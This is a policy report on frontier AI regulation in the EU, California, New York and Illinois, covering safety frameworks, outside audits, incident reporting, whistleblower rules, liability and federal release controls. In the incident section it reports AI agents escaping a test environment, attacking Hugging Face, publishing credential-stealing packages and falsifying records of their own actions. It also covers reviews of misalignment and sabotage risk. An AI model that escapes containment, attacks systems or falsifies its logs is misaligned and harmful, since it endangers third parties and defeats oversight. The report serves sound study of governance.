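The EU AI Act gives few details of how developers of models above its compute threshold should carry out their duties. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies them, and centres the process on a safety framework. A developer that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

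The Code covers more risks than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It also keeps part of METR's pause, since signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable, but they set the criteria for that judgment themselves. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, worry that so much discretion could dilute the rules. They think the problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because the Act assumes that a product's risks stay fairly stable after release.

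California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act let developers redact their published frameworks where necessary, and neither law sets the capability thresholds or the safeguards. CSIS found that legislators removed a clause from an early version of RAISE that would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach, describing mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

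These laws may not cover a company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document and meets its legal duties through a separate one, the Frontier Compliance Framework. If regulators enforce only the framework, Anthropic can keep rewriting the policy as it likes. A company worried about fines also has a reason to put as little as possible into the document the law covers.

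Governments probably copied from companies more than the reverse. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Oxford researchers who found that published company frameworks already matched much of the EU Code. In July 2025, while the state bills were still under debate, Anthropic also published a model transparency rule for legislators.

The "weakened" rating given to SB 53 against METR's 2023 text will also apply to New York's law once it takes effect. It applies to the EU too, where the law requires evaluation and risk reduction, but the framework and the promise to stop are only part of a voluntary code. No law anywhere requires a developer to pause when its protections fall behind its own thresholds.

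### Whether companies kept their promises

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B−.

The reviewers found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, or did not make clear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group, and xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier, but Z.ai had not published a framework and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

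CSIS cites two other scorecards with similarly low grades. Project Midas, which tracks the Seoul commitments, gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates risk management, gave its top-rated company 34%. These raters share a view of good practice, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Low grades also don't prove that companies broke their promises, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still get a low grade. The missing frameworks are the clearest breach, because anyone can check whether a company has published one.

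Some evidence suggests that frameworks changed what companies did. Anthropic says that it developed its classifiers to comply with its own policy, and that some competitors then built similar ones for biological weapons. In April 2026 the company restricted its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected organisations. That was consistent with the Seoul pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, but as CSIS points out, no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it. A company might also hold back such a model for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, so the case does not show that the pledge led to the decision.

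Approaching legal deadlines seem to have affected what companies publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines drew near. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That is true of the promises to pause, but publication has become more secure because California can now fine a large developer that doesn't publish.

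The most informative check on a single company was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026. The three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm and less because of safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

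METR had designed these policies to keep protections ahead of capabilities. Its researchers judged that Anthropic, the company with the highest-rated framework, was safe mostly because its models' capabilities were still limited. This evidence is limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and worked only from the confidential version of Anthropic's report. But no comparable review of another company's framework has reached such a specific judgment about whether the company's safeguards work.

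### Government testing

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institutes were to test frontier models themselves so that governments would not have to depend on developers' claims. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

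In 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS sees this as part of a general retreat from the language of safety. Testing continued, and in the United States it expanded. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them. The order that followed in June 2026 set up only a voluntary framework. Meanwhile, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and assess the implications for national security. Meta was the most prominent American developer missing from the list.

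An administration hostile to AI regulation extended government testing to more companies than its predecessor had. The arrangement suits both sides because officials learn early about military and cyber risks, and companies keep control over release. However, a developer can decline to take part, and a bad result has no automatic consequence.

No American law has required developers to routinely submit models for government testing. Executive Order 14110, while in force, only required developers to report the results of their own tests. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if the office suspects a systemic risk, but developers don't have to submit each new model for testing.

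In 2023 METR hoped for rules that would make dangerous-capability tests compulsory and allow a model to be restricted after a bad result. By that standard, government testing is "practised" in the United States and Britain. It is "weakened" in the EU, where the government can require a test but usually does not have to carry one out before a model is released.

### Outside audits

"Audit" covers two kinds of work in these debates. An outside team may test a model for dangerous capabilities, or it may check whether a developer followed its own framework. Bills and commentators often treat the two together. CSIS traced the requirement through successive drafts:

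| Rule | What happened to the requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Drafters kept it in a reduced form after heated debate | Signatories use outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before final passage | Optional; developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator |
| New York RAISE Act | The first version had it; the signed law does not | Optional, with the same disclosure |
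| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators kept it | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | The bill includes it | Not law |

California's legislators dropped the audit requirement from SB 53 even though the state's own experts had recommended outside evaluation of models. The experts made that recommendation in June 2025, in a report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Legislators added the requirement to the bill the next month and had removed it by September.

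The EU Code's exceptions to outside evaluation could turn out to be large. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified experts. The second exception matters because the field has so few auditors. Anthropic writes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. Under either exception, the Code lets companies evaluate their own models, although Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led work on part of the Code's safety chapter, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

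Illinois went further than the other states, and its legislature passed SB 315 with broad support, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). The law also covers auditors, who must write a report and identify any failure to comply, and who can face penalties of their own. CSIS worries that this could deter the small groups of independent researchers who do most of this work now. Another risk is that only large accounting or consulting firms will accept the liability, although they have less experience testing frontier models.

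While legislators argued, METR and a few developers built a voluntary practice of outside review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, examined Anthropic's case that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, with access to the unredacted text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a joint pilot on misalignment in the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

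The reviewers depend on the companies for access, and the terms have varied. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, although Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it made no redactions and did not change their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR had far more internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but readers could not check most of the reasons for them.

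Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges rejected the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that accountants in that position would probably have to step aside.

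Under the independence rules in Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation may have no financial stake in the company, and its reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The rules do not cover former partners or friends. A larger weakness is that Anthropic largely decides when a full outside review is compulsory. One is required only if the company concludes both that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research and that the public report omits important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

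In 2023, the Future of Life Institute proposed that developers should need an auditor's certificate before deploying a high-risk system. For frontier models, this proposal is rated "not adopted" in California and New York. Outside evaluation is rated "practised" in the EU because the Code requires it but the Act does not. Illinois is rated "weakened" because its audits will be compulsory and independent, but a developer can release a model without waiting for one. The first audits are due in 2028, which leaves little more than a year to find auditors who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them.

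## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

From 2028, auditors will check each large developer in Illinois once a year. To learn of an accident sooner, a regulator depends on the developer or an employee to report it. Researchers proposed laws that require developers to report accidents and protect employees who do, and both proposals have fared better than outside audits. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

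### What researchers proposed

Aviation was a common model for AI incident reporting. Airlines must report accidents, but pilots can also report near misses in confidence, and regulators usually don't punish pilots for honest mistakes they admit to. Near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes, so investigators can fix a problem before it kills anyone. Data-breach law was another model. Under EU data protection rules, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator that it has lost control of personal data, even if nobody has misused the data yet.

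The AI proposals drew on different parts of these systems. Anderljung and colleagues suggested compulsory reports of severe accidents and listed whistleblower protection among the ways to let regulators see what developers were doing. GovAI's respondents endorsed a broader practice that included near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes various proposed systems, some with conflicting designs and goals. According to the paper, as of July 2025 only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI.

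### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
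- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

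New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four categories almost word for word. In all three states, a developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt.

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment or for violations of fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model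 caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
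| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Near misses | Only as part of a report on a serious incident | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

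The states' 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police, which may not be the agency that receives ordinary reports. New York kept its 72-hour deadline even though Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to replace the bill with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

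European reports must contain much more than American ones. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code, signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and it makes later updates optional.

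On confidentiality, the states did what researchers had asked. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, with California's due to start in January 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports.

Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must report incidents, but the state attorney general can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The fines are also small. California's maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above that threshold. Developers probably care more about their reputation, or the risk of a lawsuit after a concealed accident, than about the fine.

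### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. About 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to the European AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

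Two earlier incidents became public only later. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded the public registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian government health portal, and the company has not said whether it told the Office.

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All three incidents began before then, when OpenAI already had a duty to report but did not yet face a fine for ignoring it. OpenAI's record is therefore only weak evidence of what developers will do now.

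OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent about the Ruby incident. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the whole duty hinges on the Act's definition of a serious incident. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers incidents and malfunctions of AI systems that cause one of four results, even if only indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
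- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products. After ChatGPT appeared, they added rules for the general-purpose models inside those products but did not adapt the definition, which fits a break-in at a software company poorly. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record suggests a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. "Property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack.

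The Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and so does the Code, which OpenAI signed. Both give the example of a model copying itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that the duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, the Code is voluntary, and it is unclear how bad a breach must be to count as "serious".

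It is also unclear whether the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, because the EU AI Act applies to models on the EU market. OpenAI had not intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The institute thinks the attack was still reportable, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July while the incident was under way. A future incident that involved only internal models might go unreported. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, gives some support to a broader reading because it refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use". But a recital can only guide interpretation and does not create a duty by itself.

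The institute favours this broader reading and is not neutral. *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* discloses that the institute's director advised the AI Office on the Code. If anything, that role makes the institute's doubts about the Act's wording more credible.

California's law was also in force, but whether it covered the Hugging Face attack is even less clear. There was no physical harm, and losses of $1 billion seem very unlikely, so only the deception category could apply. Some agents falsified the records of their own actions. OpenAI was testing their hacking and not trying to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not have excused the company from reporting. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law also covers only models above the compute threshold, and it is not publicly known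 whether the internal model exceeded it.

California's definition is broader than the EU's in that it counts intangible property, so a large enough cyberattack would qualify even if it caused no physical damage.

### How much developers should have to report

Critics argue that definitions this narrow mean companies have to report almost nothing. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs the Institute for Law & AI's work on American policy, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

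The institute has drafted amendments to SB 53 in response to a California executive order that asks state officials to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents. Developers would have to report when a model got around their controls or carried out a cyberattack on its own, or when someone gained unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no harm followed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, regardless of how much compute went into them. Officials could demand records and testimony and warn other developers with the same weakness.

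There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition of a reportable incident. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and agents often break rules in minor ways. A company worried about fines might report every violation, and a small state office could then overlook the important ones. Writing reports also takes time from the engineers trying to contain the problem, and each report describes a weakness that a thief could use.

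This is a good argument against reporting everything, but it doesn't justify the present definitions, which are vague and narrow. DLA Piper notes that industry has broadly criticized the EU's terms as confusing, and California's deception category requires developers to make a judgment about catastrophic risk without being able to do so confidently. A list of observable events would be broader and easier to apply. For example, developers can tell whether one of their agents has broken into another company's computers. The regulator would receive many reports of such break-ins only if they were common, in which case it needs to know about them.

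The worry about volume is more serious for near misses, because almost any failed test could count as one. Aviation handles this by protecting people who report near misses from punishment. The institute suggests a milder protection for the EU, where the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. For California, it would also require developers to report near misses they consider important to public safety, which would limit the number of reports but give developers a lot of discretion.

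Anderljung and colleagues proposed reporting only accidents above a certain severity. By that standard, accident reporting is rated "adopted" in the EU and California, and New York and Illinois will get the same rating in January. But none of OpenAI's three incidents clearly met the definition of severity in either law in force.

Near-miss reporting is "not adopted" in any of the four jurisdictions. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories have to supply near-miss data only as part of a report on an actual serious incident. The states' deception category covers one kind of near miss, since it does not require harm, but this is much narrower than the general near-miss reporting that GovAI's respondents endorsed.

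### Protection for employees

If a developer misjudges an incident or hides it, its staff may be the only other people who know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids developers to use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

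Employees in California can enforce these rights in court. An employee must first show that speaking up contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem in someone else's project has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, so it doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

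The whistleblower sections apply to general-purpose models of any size, so an employee can be protected for raising concerns about a model below the compute threshold, even though the developer has no duty to report incidents involving it.

The internal reporting duties in Illinois's frontier AI law closely follow California's, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features. Illinois left out California's rules on proof and legal fees, and its law gives individuals no right to sue, so an employee who suffers retaliation would have to use the state's older Whistleblower Act. Neither state's law lists retaliation as a finable violation.

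The final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the whistleblower clause that an earlier version contained. It preserves employees' rights under other laws but adds no new ones.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also wanted a whistleblower channel at the AI Office. The Office opened one in November 2025.

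Anderljung and colleagues asked for whistleblower protection without specifying whom it should cover. By that low standard, the proposal is "adopted" in California, will be in Illinois from January, and is "not adopted" in New York. The EU's version is "weakened" because the directive protects people who report a breach of the rules, and an employee may see a serious danger that doesn't involve one.

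## Licensing, release controls, liability, shutdown powers and pauses

Audits and incident reports can alert a government to a dangerous model, but they do not empower it to keep the model off the market or make the developer pay for harm. Researchers and campaigners proposed such powers in 2023, but legislators have enacted very few of them. In the summer of 2026, the US government kept leading models from two companies away from the general public for two to three weeks each without a new law from Congress.

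### Licensing

The main argument for licensing is that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have copied them. Supporters say a fine would come too late, so the government should decide whether to allow a release before it happens. Opponents reply that officials may be slow or badly informed, and that large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new ones.

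OpenAI was the best-known supporter of licensing. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed licensing advanced general-purpose models in a framework they published that September. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

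Congress, California, New York, Illinois and the EU have not enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models, so licensing is rated "not adopted" in all five cases.

A president probably could not create a licensing system alone. Just Security, a legal journal, argued in June 2026 that an order requiring permits would need an existing or new statute behind it, and that the courts would quickly stop an order without one. A licensing law passed by Congress would raise free speech problems, because American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. To survive a court challenge, a law would probably need clear standards, quick decisions and a right of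 appeal, all of which are harder to write than a duty to publish a safety framework.

### Liability

The Future of Life Institute proposed strict liability in April 2023. Strict liability is attractive for a new technology because it gives developers a financial reason to find out which precautions work, so regulators don't need to know.

SB 1047 would have set a weaker standard, requiring developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the bill's cost threshold,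 the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

None of the three state laws that followed contains this duty of care. A large developer in California that meets its framework and reporting duties has not broken SB 53, even if its model contributes to a catastrophe. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the final version cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

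Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law. California made such suits slightly easier with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability.

Europe has come closer to the original proposal. The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss, including death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Measured against the institute's proposal, strict liability counts as "not adopted"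 in the United States and will count as "weakened" in the EU when the directive starts to apply within days.

Even the strictest form of liability would work poorly for the disasters that worried the safety community most. A company with $500 million in annual revenue could not pay damages of several billion dollars. Bankruptcy would cap its losses, and the public would bear the rest. Compulsory insurance would cover some of the remainder, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require it.

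### Shutdown powers

Muehlhauser's April 2023 list included a way to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly. SB 1047 would have required this by law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

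The bill would have required developers to describe, in their own safety protocols, the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. The government could not have triggered one itself. Supporters of open models still feared that a developer would be responsible for copies it could no longer reach, and legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the most controversial provisions of SB 1047 and says that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include it. Even the strictest negotiators of the EU AI Act never considered a shutdown duty, and experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

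The EU has a weaker power to stop a model after release. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. This affects sales in the EU, but it would not stop a developer from running the model elsewhere, and it does not require the developer to build a way to shut the model down.

Members of Congress have also proposed the idea again. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes the newly introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address frontier risks and the president's power over models. Neither has become law, so the shutdown duty is classified as "not adopted".

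### The 2023 pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a public and verifiable six-month pause that included all the main developers. It also asked them to use the time to write shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the companies did not quickly agree to pause, governments were to impose a moratorium. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were among the first to sign.

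No leading developer stopped training and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. No government has adopted that ban either.

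The letter's six-month pause was easy to understand but hard to defend in detail, because six months might be too short to produce good safety protocols and developers could keep buying chips and improving their methods in the meantime. Conditional pauses in company safety frameworks avoided a fixed period by linking the stop to a test result, and some companies followed them for a time. The letter's pause counts as "not adopted".

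### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration briefly considered something close to a licence after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected.

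The administration then drafted a voluntary system and almost abandoned that too. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly told Trump that some in the industry worried voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and help China. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. His supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing of advanced models compulsory.

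Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the following process:

- Agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
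- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may choose together which partners get the model early, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's trigger is therefore a secret capability threshold, whereas Executive Order 14110 used a public threshold for the number of training operations. A model trained with little compute could qualify. The test does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, which the state laws do.

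Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration completed it in early August but refused to publish it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding the details.

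### The export directive and GPT-5.6

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration required a licence to export two AI models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs permission for exports that might not otherwise require it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos and Fable, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Export law can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees.

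Although the letter did not forbid American customers to use the models, Anthropic disabled both for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality quickly enough. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the letter. Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities".

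The Commerce Department later let specific trusted partners have the models, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards before the withdrawal. Lutnick said the decision followed an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

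Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer or that only about 20 partners would have the model at first.

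OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its 26 June announcement, saying that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government and that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. It released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has made the fullest case that the administration's steps amount to a licensing system, in the think tank's article and again in October in the legal publication Lawfare. He accepts that no single step created one, but argues that together they have that effect because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the request for GPT-5.6 just after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, and Conner is certain that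 OpenAI took this into account.

People with quite different politics reached similar conclusions. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the supposedly voluntary programme was in practice an involuntary approval system. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the order for rejecting licences but warned that it could still favour established companies and give later administrations too much leverage.

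The government can also press developers without threatening them, because all the leading ones want federal contracts. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes three ways a voluntary review could become a condition of doing business. Congress could require agencies to buy only reviewed models. The executive branch could write the requirement into its purchasing rules. Or a single agency could score bidders higher for taking part, and contractors could then demand the same from the companies that supply their models. This happened with FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud computing, which began as guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and later became law.

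Companies had also seen the government act against Anthropic after a contract dispute. Months before the order, it had named the company a supply-chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

After Axios reported in July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that release decisions belong entirely to the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The order's text supports this, since it rules out mandatory licences, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The Federation still calls the programme the first federal review framework for frontier models. The export letter named one company, concerned foreign access and was in effect for 18 days.

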